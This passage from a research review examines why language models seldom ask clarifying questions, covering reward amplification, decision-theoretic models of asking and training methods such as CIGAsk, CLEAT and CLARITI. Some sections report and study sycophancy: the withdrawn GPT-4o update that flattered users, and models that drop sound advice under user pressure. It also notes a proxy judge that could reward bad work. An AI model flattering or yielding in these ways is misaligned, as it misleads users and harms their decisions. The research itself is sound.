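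It is less clear that the models learned when to ask. Llama 2's decisions matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, while asking equally often at random would have matched 52.1%. It did better at answering directly when its answer would be right (61.9%, against 55.4% for random decisions).

Besides accounting for later turns, the new labels had the advantage of using the answer each user wanted, which the ordinary reward model was never given. The gain over ordinary labels was larger on questions with a single answer (about 7 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5 points), although questions with one answer shouldn't need clarification. The simulated users knew the answers, so their replies may have contained hints, even though Zhang and colleagues removed any reply that gave the answer away.

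Zhang and colleagues say they only "speculate" that annotators' limited view causes the problem. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) reports some evidence from people. For each of 100 ambiguous questions, three annotators chose between answering a clarifying question to get one fitting answer and getting the answers to every reading at once. The majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the full list in 33. So people often want a clarifying question when they know what will follow it. But the alternative was a list rather than a single guess, and nobody judged the clarifying question on its own first, so the test doesn't show that seeing the next turn changed anyone's mind.

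### How a modest preference becomes a habit

If annotators prefer answers over questions, even by a modest margin, training can amplify that preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain the mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main theorem covers any behaviour that can be measured in a reply, including asking a question.

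In an idealised version of training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of training. If every question earns one reward and every direct answer earns another, this becomes

new odds of asking = old odds × e^(β × (reward for asking − reward for answering))

Suppose a model responds to 10% of vague requests with a clarifying question, and annotators prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. If β is the weight that training gives to reward, training with β = 1 would reduce the rate of asking to 3.9%, and β = 3 would reduce it to 0.6%. If annotators instead saw how the exchange turned out and preferred the clarifying question 73% of the time, the same training would raise the rate to 23% with β = 1 or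 69% with β = 3.

Training thus magnifies whatever preference the reward model has learned. Shapira and colleagues write that this pressure "can amplify but does not create" the bias, which must come from the reward and so from the annotators. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and these scores predicted the direction in which training changed the model's behaviour. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before preference training.

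The formula also shows that the result depends on how often the model initially asks questions. If it asks about only 0.1% of vague requests to begin with, there are few questions for anyone to judge, and even favourable labels and β = 3 raise the rate to just 2%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, feedback pushed the model towards what pleases people at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

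Besides the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the update included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

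OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness, because they used much the same kind of feedback that had helped to train the model. OpenAI let a small group of users try the new model and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. The warning came from expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model and could describe their unease in words. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and released the model anyway, which it later said was "the wrong call".

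The episode concerned flattery and agreement, not clarifying questions. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports a version trained without the button data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed.

### Changing position for a reason, or under pressure

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that the problem has a more fundamental cause than biased annotators. By "repair" they mean changing position for a good reason, such as new evidence, not fixing a misunderstanding. They call it "pluralistic" because they want assistants to keep reasonable disagreement visible instead of agreeing with whoever is talking.

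In one of their examples, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The assistant warns that such a fund needs to be stable and easy to withdraw. The user replies that this is too cautious and asks the assistant to confirm the plan. The assistant gives in and confirms it, even though the user has offered no new argument.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that no single reply can reveal this, because it depends on how two replies relate and what the user said between them. When a user is annoyed, the reply that ends the annoyance earns the best score. Training on scores for single replies therefore teaches the model to give in.

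They propose scoring the change instead. For each reply that follows pressure, the score multiplies three numbers. The first is 1 if the reply presents its view as one of several, and 0 if not. The second is 1 if the reply names the disagreement, and 0 if not. The third is 0 for giving in, 0.5 for a mixed case, and 1 for a principled change or for holding firm with a reason. The cryptocurrency reply scores 0.

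In 198 conversations of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view 73% of the time, and in 100 conversations GPT-4o did so 81% of the time. Their average scores were 0.21 and 0.14. About a third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards them was sometimes reasonable. The coders also had to record unclear cases as giving in. The experiment didn't compare ways of training, so it can't explain why these models often yield to pressure.

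Scores for single replies could reflect the distinction, because annotators normally read the conversation before they score the next reply. In Shapira and colleagues' mathematics, too, the prompt can be a whole dialogue. An annotator who reads the cryptocurrency exchange can see that the user added nothing, and could mark the second reply down for that if instructed to.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) supports this view. It replaced a single overall reward with five separate terms, including ones for resisting pressure, using the evidence provided and being factually correct. The training examples varied both the pressure and the evidence. This cut one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test that used a kind of pressure absent from training. The method doesn't require anyone to rate whole conversations.

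A reward that only discourages changes of mind would cause the opposite problem by teaching models to resist good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests for this by following a model's first answer with either bare disagreement or new evidence. A good model should respond differently to each. *FIGS* (2026) points out that an earlier test, SycEval, counted every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the model had accepted a sound correction.

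Rewards for whole conversations can catch many later failures that a judgment of the second reply would miss. *SPINE* (2026) found that every model it tested abandoned correct positions more often as conversations grew longer. But such a reward depends on what the judge knows when the conversation ends. The cryptocurrency investor might leave the conversation delighted, but would rate it very differently after losing the fund.

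Clarifying questions can produce the same kind of misplaced satisfaction. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the instructions. People who had answered questions were more satisfied (5.3 out of 7, against 4.9) and felt better understood, but they accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also spent about a third less time reading.

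They accepted more of the sound recommendations too (76% against 61%), perhaps partly because the assistant had tailored these to their answers. But they were more likely to accept a fault on a topic they had been asked about (60%) than on another topic (43%). Rewarding a model for satisfaction at the end of the conversation would encourage it to ask questions, but would also reward the false confidence that questions can create.

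### Other reasons why models might not ask

Models may ask too few questions because their training data contains too few examples of asking. In the conversations used to train Mistral to answer, only 11.8% of samples included a question from the assistant. More examples can help in narrow tasks. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which item a person means. After 150 training episodes, it had learned almost perfectly when to ask, but it got only 35% of cases right when it needed to ask two or more questions.

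Training on examples helped less with open-ended writing in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025). Training on synthetic dialogues full of questions lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.51 to 0.47 and Qwen 2.5's from 0.50 to 0.46, while reinforcement learning raised Qwen's to 0.65. A version of GPT-4o trained on real meetings and brainstorming sessions scored 0.57, so the quality of the examples probably matters as well as their number.

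System prompts also affect how often models ask. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary but not to overuse them, its follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2%, but their timing matched people's no better than chance. System prompts probably don't explain the change in Mistral, since the versions differed in how much training they had received.

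Product decisions matter too. Claude Code, which Anthropic trains to ask, shows that a developer that wants questions can get them.

The idea that users dislike being asked has the least support. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment rated the two questions' usefulness at 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 on average, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. But these questions were unusually good. The researchers had chosen the best of three candidates each time, and participants could answer by picking one of two options. Paid participants may also be more patient than someone in a hurry, and a model that asks badly could easily make people dislike being asked.

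### The signal or the view

The problem seems to come more from what annotators see and know than from the use of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues kept the comparisons but changed what the labels were based on, and their models asked more. Shapira and colleagues' mathematics also supports this, since training on comparisons can make a model ask more or less depending on which reply people prefer.

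The form of the training signal may still be part of the problem, because a comparison can record that a question was preferred to an answer but not which ambiguity made the question worth asking. This could be one reason why Llama 2 learned to ask far more often while its choice of when to ask stayed close to chance. Weak models and imperfect simulated users could also explain that result.

A direct test would have the same annotators judge the same questions and answers twice, once after seeing only the first reply and once after completing the exchange and checking the result. Training a separate copy of a current model on each set of labels would show how much of the models' failure to ask questions comes from annotators judging only the first reply.

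## When is it better to ask than to act?

A model trained on labels that favour good questions still has to decide when one is worth asking. Each question takes some of the user's time, and many requests are clear enough to act on. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a way to weigh that time against the mistakes a question could prevent.

Suppose the assistant with the board report is 70% sure that "easier" means "shorter". If it guessed wrong, the user would spend 30 minutes reading the result, explaining the problem and checking a second version. Answering a question would take 2 minutes. Acting at once would use an average of 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes of the user's time, so the assistant should ask. If it is 95% sure, acting would use an average of only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes, so it should go ahead. The two options take the same time on average when it is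 about 93% sure.

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the answer is known beforehand. Here, a reliable answer is worth 9 minutes at 70% confidence and 1.5 minutes at 95%. The assistant should ask when that value is more than the 2 minutes lost by asking, so it should ask at 70% but not at 95%. The value of an answer is different from the amount of information in it, which is measured in bits. Asking whether the board meets on Monday or Tuesday could yield one bit, but the answer is worth nothing if the assistant would write the same report either way.

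Zhang and colleagues' training labels contain a simple version of this calculation. In the football example, asking which sport people meant was worth a third of a correct answer, and the tie-breaking rule gave every question a very small penalty.

### Unsure users and hidden mistakes

Some users can't answer the question. If a user can answer only half the time, asking still takes 2 minutes of their time, and the assistant has to guess the other half. At 70% confidence, the user then loses an average of 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5 minutes if the assistant asks, which is still better than the 9 minutes lost if it guesses without asking. But the confidence level at which the assistant should stop asking falls from 93% to 87%.

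This assumes that users who don't know the answer say so. If they instead pick one of the two readings at random and the assistant can't tell, answers overall will be right 75% of the time. Asking and following the answer then takes 2 + 0.25 × 30 = 9.5 minutes on average, slightly more than acting without asking. Whether a question is worth asking can therefore depend on whether it includes an "I'm not sure" option.

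An assistant has more reason to ask when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose it is about to cut sections from the only copy of a report that took 50 hours to write. Even if it is 95% sure what the user wants, acting would lose 150 minutes on average, and it should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure. Saving a copy first is often better than asking, because a mistake would then lose only 30 minutes.

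Unnoticed mistakes also waste a lot of time. Suppose the user spots half of the assistant's wrong guesses and loses 30 minutes to each, while the rest reach the board and waste 300 minutes each. The average mistake then wastes 165 minutes, so the assistant should ask unless it is about 99% sure. A developer who relied on users' complaints would count the unnoticed mistakes as zero, estimate the average at 15 minutes, and make the assistant stop asking once it was 87% sure.

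| Situation | Average cost of acting when 95% sure | Average cost of asking when 95% sure | Ask if less sure than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 93% |
| The user can answer only half the time | 1.5 minutes | 2.75 minutes | 87% |
| Half of mistakes go unnoticed and cost 300 minutes | 8.25 minutes | 2 minutes | 98.8% |
| A mistake destroys 50 hours of work | 150 minutes | 2 minutes | 99.9% |

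The assistant could also state its assumption, such as "I'll take 'easier' to mean shorter," and start work. Suppose the user needs half a minute to read this and, four times out of five, catches a wrong assumption early enough to lose only 5 minutes instead of the full 30. A wrong assumption then wastes 10 minutes on average. With these numbers, the assistant should ask when it is less than 85% sure, state its assumption between 85% and 97.5%, and simply act above that.

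Stating an assumption saves time only if the user sees it early, as the director saw the hovering block in the Lego experiment. Wen and colleagues' research agents stated their assumptions too late to save time.

All these calculations depend on the assistant's confidence being accurate. An assistant that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time will act instead of asking, and the user will lose 9 minutes on average when a question would have taken 2. The calculations also leave out any interpretation the assistant hasn't considered, such as surgery in the shortened question about tranexamic acid.

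### Assistants that calculated whether to ask

Researchers applied this reasoning to software long before chatbots were common. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability, p, that they wanted to see their calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead. The expected utility, or average value, of going ahead was

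p × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if they don't)

LookOut could calculate the same thing for asking and for doing nothing, then choose the option with the highest result. For example, suppose acting scores 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 if not, doing nothing scores the reverse, and asking scores 0.8 either way. The program should do nothing when p is below 20%, ask when p is between 20% and 80%, and act when p is above 80%. If the user is busy and an interruption lowers the score for asking to 0.7, the program should ask only when p is between 30% and 70%. If the score for asking falls below 0.5, asking is never the best option.

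Horvitz also recommended "doing less" when the program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish the job. An assistant could similarly simplify one page of the board report before changing the rest, so that the user has only one page to reject if the guess is wrong.

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) applied the same approach to grounding. Its system, Quartet, estimated where a conversation might have gone wrong. The person might be talking to someone else, the system might have misheard the words or misunderstood their meaning, or the two might not agree on what they were doing together. Quartet then chose the response with the highest expected utility, such as asking for a repeat, confirming its best guess or stating what it was about to do.

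In one demonstration, a visitor told a computer receptionist that he had a friend on the third floor and asked whether it could get him. The speech recogniser garbled the request. Quartet estimated that it had probably misheard, so the receptionist apologised and asked the visitor to repeat himself. In another, a user kept rejecting what a slide-show program did, and at first the program asked the user to confirm its guesses. After the third turn, the chance that the whole conversation had broken down was high enough to make trying to diagnose the problem the better choice. An assistant that keeps building on a wrong reading would benefit from a similar rule.

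Paek and Horvitz chose questions by calculating the value of each possible piece of evidence and picking the highest. Considering every sequence of questions would be exact but impractical, so such systems usually look only one question ahead. This can miss questions that are useful only in combination. For example, if a report needs changing only when the board is new and the meeting is short, asking about either fact alone may not seem worthwhile.

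Both papers show how an assistant could make these decisions, but neither tests whether people got more done as a result. Paek and Horvitz built their first models by hand, using factors that earlier research had found important. Someone has to supply the probabilities and judge how bad each outcome would be, which is much harder for an assistant that accepts any request than for one that only schedules meetings.

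### When people leave a misunderstanding alone

People don't repair every misunderstanding either. The linguistics paper *We’re running out of fuel* proposes that whether they do depends on whether they notice the problem, how much trouble the misunderstanding would cause, and how much effort the repair would take. The last two closely match the quantities in the board-report calculation.

The title comes from Avianca Flight 52, which crashed on Long Island in January 1990 after circling for an hour near New York's JFK airport. The first officer told the controller, "We're running out of fuel", and the controller replied, "Okay." The crew hadn't used "mayday" or "pan pan", the standard words for an emergency, so the controller concluded that their lives were not in immediate danger. A controller eventually asked whether the plane had enough fuel to reach the airport, but received no reply.

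Both sides would have done almost anything to fix the misunderstanding, but neither knew about it. US safety investigators later recommended that controllers watch for possible emergencies even when crews don't use the standard words. As in the example of the only copy of a report, even a small chance of misunderstanding justifies a question when a mistake would be catastrophic.

The psychologist Herbert Clark once ordered English breakfast tea in a café. The server asked, "That was Earl Grey?", and Clark said, "Right," though he knew it was a mistake. He later explained that speakers may accept a misunderstanding because it is "too trivial, disrupting, or embarrassing to correct".

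Repair can cause a loss of face, which a calculation in minutes leaves out. The paper also cites the crash of a Japanese cargo flight whose junior crew didn't correct the captain's errors, which an earlier analysis attributed to norms about rank. Lives were at stake, but speaking up was hard for the junior crew. An AI assistant has no face to lose, but annotators who prefer direct answers can similarly discourage it from asking questions. Repair can also have social benefits, since asking a friend to repeat something shows interest in what they are saying.

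People may know that something is wrong without knowing what, so noticing a problem isn't always enough. In one of the paper's examples, a customer who wants to buy a television phones a repair centre by mistake. The operator asks, "Seventeen inch?", and the customer says, "Okay." Several more questions follow, but they don't help much because neither person asks what kind of business the customer has called. Similarly, it doesn't help much for an assistant to ask how short the report should be if the user never wanted it shorter.

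This account is a starting point for research, and the evidence for it so far is a handful of examples. The paper relies on guesses about what some of the speakers wanted, and it makes no predictions about cases where the downsides are closely balanced.

Asking can also save a listener the effort of reasoning about why the speaker chose particular words and not others, as with the robot told not to go into the water. In 2020, van Arkel and colleagues used computer simulations to compare this reasoning with a simple form of repair, in which the listener signals trouble, for example by saying "Huh?", and the speaker tries again. Simple repair could replace much of the reasoning, although conversations took longer. Asking can therefore be sensible even when the listener could eventually work out the meaning alone.

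### When both sides want the same thing

In the calculations so far, the assistant makes all the decisions and the user just answers. In a conversation, the user also decides what to say, and may say more than usual to help the assistant learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game.

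In this game, the person and the assistant each choose an action at every step. The situation then changes, and both receive the same reward, R(situation, person's action, assistant's action; θ). The symbol θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the assistant starts with only a probability for each possibility. Both try to maximise the expected total of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

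where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

This formula treats a question as an action that takes time now and may increase later rewards, so the assistant has a reason to ask whenever it expects the gain to outweigh the time lost. The person has a reason to give informative answers, and to correct the assistant unprompted, because they also benefit if it learns. The board-report calculation is a very small assistance game, with one decision and a user who always answers.

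Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that a person should sometimes choose a slightly worse action to teach a robot what they want. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples.

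If the robot sees the person make two staples, it will conclude that they strongly prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of both, worth 50. The person therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 at first to gain 4.1 later. A learner that assumes people always do what is best for the task at hand would misread this choice, because the person made it to show the robot what they want.

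Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards. A program stood in for the person, and its demonstrations worked better when it designed them to teach than when it headed for the highest reward. People might teach less skilfully than the program.

Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that assistance games improve on learning a reward first and acting on it afterwards, because a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) covers both learning and acting. An assistant can then plan its work around what it expects to learn, whereas fitting a reward model in advance leaves no way to ask this particular user anything. The assistant might fix the spelling in the board report straight away, since every reading of "easier" allows that, and ask about length only when a decision depends on the answer.

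### Building houses without a blueprint

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to work out how to help from what the person does. Both receive a point for each correct block they place or remove, and lose one for each mistake.

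Assistants trained with PPO, a standard method, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks they placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for a useful move. The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house on average, compared with at most 7% for versions trained with PPO.

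Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers train language models on example answers. A simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitating assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

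AssistanceZero learned to use corrections without special training in repair. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others too. Breaking one block, like saying "I meant the jargon", showed what was wrong with the whole result.

The assistant could only move, place blocks and break blocks, so the experiment doesn't show that assistance games produce good clarifying questions. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare this assistant with one trained on human preferences, because they found that method hard to apply in Minecraft, where it is difficult to say whether a single step to the left is better than a step up.

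They also outline how to train a language model this way. Chat messages would be the actions, a second model would play a user with a particular task, and a third, the judge, would check at the end whether the assistant had completed it. This would give the assistant a reason to ask questions and less reason to flatter the user, because the judge would score it against the real task. But in this version, the judge's score is a proxy for the user's real reward. If a bad report could earn a high score, training would reward the assistant for writing one.

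### What if the assistant misunderstands people?

An assistant in one of these games has to know how people's behaviour relates to what they want. If its model of people is wrong, it can ask a good question and still draw the wrong conclusion from the answer. Clark's server, for example, asked about the right thing and got a clear answer. An assistant that assumed people always answer truthfully would record that he wanted Earl Grey, and might never ask again.

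Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined one version of this problem by varying how rational the robot expected the person to be, a setting much like β in the formula for human choices. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. It learned nothing from what it saw if it expected random behaviour, while too many goals could explain the same path if it expected perfect behaviour.

One reply is to learn the model of people from data. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of how people build. Two that simply maximised the reward predicted real people's actions poorly and finished houses much too fast. Models that imitated people predicted individual actions best, but their small errors added up and they built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning predicted actions nearly as well and gave a realistic pace. After ten minutes, the model they chose had completed 75% of the house,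 compared with 80% for real people. But the imitation data came from only five people building houses, and a model of how people say what they want would need to cover far more kinds of behaviour.

Researchers have also relaxed the assumption that people act perfectly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to solve these games that also works when the person isn't fully rational. In its solutions, the person teaches and the assistant interprets the person's actions as teaching. The assistant still needs to know how the person departs from rationality. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

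The problem is harder when the person doesn't know θ either. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers someone who has to learn which of several options they like by trying them. Their early choices may be experiments, and an assistant that treats these as settled preferences will learn the wrong thing. The board-report user, too, may not know what would make the report easier until they see a draft. Two short samples could then be more useful than a question, because the user and the assistant would both be learning what the user wants.

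*AvE* describes an assistant that tries to increase what the person can do, so that they can reach whatever goal they have, instead of trying to infer the goal. This is useful when there are too many possible goals to list. For the board report, such an assistant might keep the original and mark each change separately, so that the user could easily undo a wrong guess. The user would still have to decide which changes to keep.

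## Can models be trained to ask useful clarifying questions?

To train a model to ask clarifying questions, researchers usually take a complete request, remove part of it and give the model the rest. A simulated user, which has the complete request, answers the model's questions. Because the researchers know what they removed, they can score how much of it the questions recovered. They couldn't do this with real requests unless someone had recorded what each user meant.

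STaR-GATE (2024) was an early method of this kind. It ran many practice conversations, kept the ones that most increased the probability of a good answer for that user, and trained the model on them. Li, Wu and Meng point out in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) that this method doesn't credit each question separately. A useless question in a successful conversation is reinforced as much as the question that made it succeed.

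CollabLLM (2025) scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, much as Zhang and colleagues' labels accounted for the next answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports that CollabLLM's reward combines task performance, efficiency and engagement, and that its developers also tried it with real people on open-ended writing. Rewarding efficiency discourages needless questions. Engagement is riskier to reward, since the people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment felt better understood after answering questions but accepted more faulty recommendations.

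### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

Li and colleagues' own method, CIGAsk, rewards the decision to ask separately from the content of the question. In one of their examples, a table gives a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses it can use to reduce later taxes) for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for the amount without giving a year. GPT-4o plays the user, who means 2019. The model sees the table and the request, and can ask up to three questions before it answers.

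The model tries each request five times, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. An attempt scores up to 1 for how closely the final answer matches the correct one. If the request is ambiguous, the attempt gains 0.3 for asking anything at all and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for answering directly. Each question also earns an information-gain reward:

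0.3 × [log P(correct answer, with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)]

P is the probability that a copy of the model, kept fixed during training, assigns to the correct answer. The logarithm is natural, and Li and colleagues limit the difference in brackets to between −0.5 and 2.

The correct answer for 2019 is 73,260. Suppose the fixed copy gives it a probability of 45% without a reply. If the model asks, "Which period are you asking about?", and the user says December 31, 2019, the probability doubles to 90%. The gain is the natural log of 2, or 0.69, and the reward is 0.21. If the model asks, "Could you provide more context?", and the user only repeats the request, the probability stays at 45% and the reward is zero. A misleading reply that cut the probability to 9% would give a gain of −1.61. The limit would raise this to −0.5, so the reward would be −0.15.

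| What the model does | Answer | Information gain | Bonus or penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request: asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.51 |
| Ambiguous request: asks for "more context", then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ambiguous request: guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous request: guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
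| Clear request: asks anyway, then answers correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Clear request: answers correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Training rescales the question rewards and the end-of-conversation rewards separately, so these totals are only a rough guide to the behavior it encourages. They do show why CIGAsk needs both the bonus and the information gain. The bonus is the same for a useless question as for a good one, and the information gain is zero when the model never asks.

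Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 requests about financial tables and text. Their 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests, and its answers scored 0.795. A version trained only on example conversations never asked and scored 0.581. Without the bonus, the CIGAsk model asked on only 17% of ambiguous requests. Without the information gain reward, it still asked on 76%, but its answers after a question scored 0.700 instead of 0.768. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern fits each reward's purpose.

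The model also asked about 26% of the clear requests. Only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so roughly six in ten of the requests it asked about were clear. The method doesn't always lead to this many unnecessary questions. When Li and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2, a Google model, that model asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

CIGAsk requires the correct answer to each training request and a label for whether the request is ambiguous. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, do not use the ambiguity label. They trained a small model to watch a customer-service agent and ask the user a question when the result of an action showed that something was missing. The small model's reward for asking is the resulting increase in the probability of a written statement of the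 user's goal, and it receives zero for staying silent.

Across shop and airline tasks, this training raised the agent's success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%, with an average of 1.3 questions per task. The untrained version asked 4.2 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 14.9%. A version trained on another model's ratings of its questions lowered it further, to 13.2%. The improvement is small, but the comparison suggests that questions another model rates highly may not help the agent.

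### Comparing asking with carrying on

A question can be informative without being useful, like the one about which day the board meets. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline, where it would help to ask about the arrival deadline but not about the preferred airline. CIGAsk largely avoids this problem because it measures the probability of the correct answer. Deng and colleagues measure the probability of the user's whole goal, so a question can earn a reward by revealing a part of the goal that doesn't affect what the agent does next.

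CLEAT measures the difference directly. At some point in a task, the system lists things it could ask about, such as the budget or the travel date. Training then runs the rest of the task several times from that point. In some runs the agent first asks about one of the listed items. In others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something later. The simulated user has the same hidden goal in every run. The value of the question is

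average score after asking − average score after carrying on

Suppose the agent books a suitable flight 70% of the time after asking about the deadline and 40% of the time otherwise. The value of the question is the difference, 0.3. If the agent later learns to ask about deadlines on its own, its success rate without prompting may rise to 65%, and prompting it to ask then adds only 0.05. CLEAT therefore keeps measuring these values throughout training.

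The measurements are used to train both a controller to predict the value of each possible question and the agent to make better use of the answers. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests. In travel planning it reached 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% before training. In two other tests its lead was less than one point, smaller than the variation between training runs. When they guided training by information gain instead of predicted value, scores were lower in all six tests they compared, and in two of them scores were lower than with no guidance.

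The agent sometimes answered correctly without clearing everything up. On requests with missing information, CLEAT answered 48% correctly but resolved every missing point in only 35%. The method would also be hard to use outside a simulation, because a person can't repeat the same conversation without remembering the earlier versions.

### Questions that a user can answer

Even a relevant question is useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) accounted for this when they trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks about software problems before a separate coding agent starts to fix them.

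Vijayvargiya and colleagues first sorted the gaps in real problem reports into six kinds, such as missing error messages, missing software versions and unclear expected behaviour. When they had GPT-5 remove some of these details from complete reports, the coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and other evidence of the fault seemed to matter most, although the estimates for the six kinds overlap. They argue that the details people omit most often are not the ones that matter most. Their evidence is unclear, because their text gives expected behaviour as the most common omission, while their table gives error information.

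In training, CLARITI reads an incomplete report and writes a set of questions. Four scores count equally towards its reward:

- the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer
- the share that aren't generic or near-copies of other questions
- the share whose answers appear in the complete report
- how important the requested kind of information is to success

The checks are applied in this order, and a set of questions that fails an early check earns nothing from the later ones. Without the first check, the model could score well by asking for information already in the report, since the complete report would contain it too.

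The table shows the results on 250 problems, with GPT-5 playing the user. A question counts as answerable if its answer is missing from the incomplete report but appears in the complete one.

| Who asks the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
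| Nobody, but the agent has the complete report | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three problems out of 250, so the two are about equally good at getting the problem solved. CLARITI's main advantage is that it asks 41% fewer questions. It recovers three-quarters of the performance the agent lost to the missing information.

However, the simulated user can answer only about one of CLARITI's three questions. A real user might answer more, because they can often run a command or take a screenshot that wasn't in the original report. They might also answer fewer, because they may forget details, while the simulated user always has the complete report.

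When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the answerability score, the share of problems solved dropped to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm. But the share of questions that were answerable fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano, also at 34%, solved 29.6% of the problems. Something else about that training run probably contributed to the drop.

### Asking too much, too little, or several things at once

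General-purpose agents can ask questions without special training, but some do it much better than others. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of long tasks and ran agents on each version several times to see whether the missing information mattered in practice. They also gave five models a tool for asking a simulated user questions.

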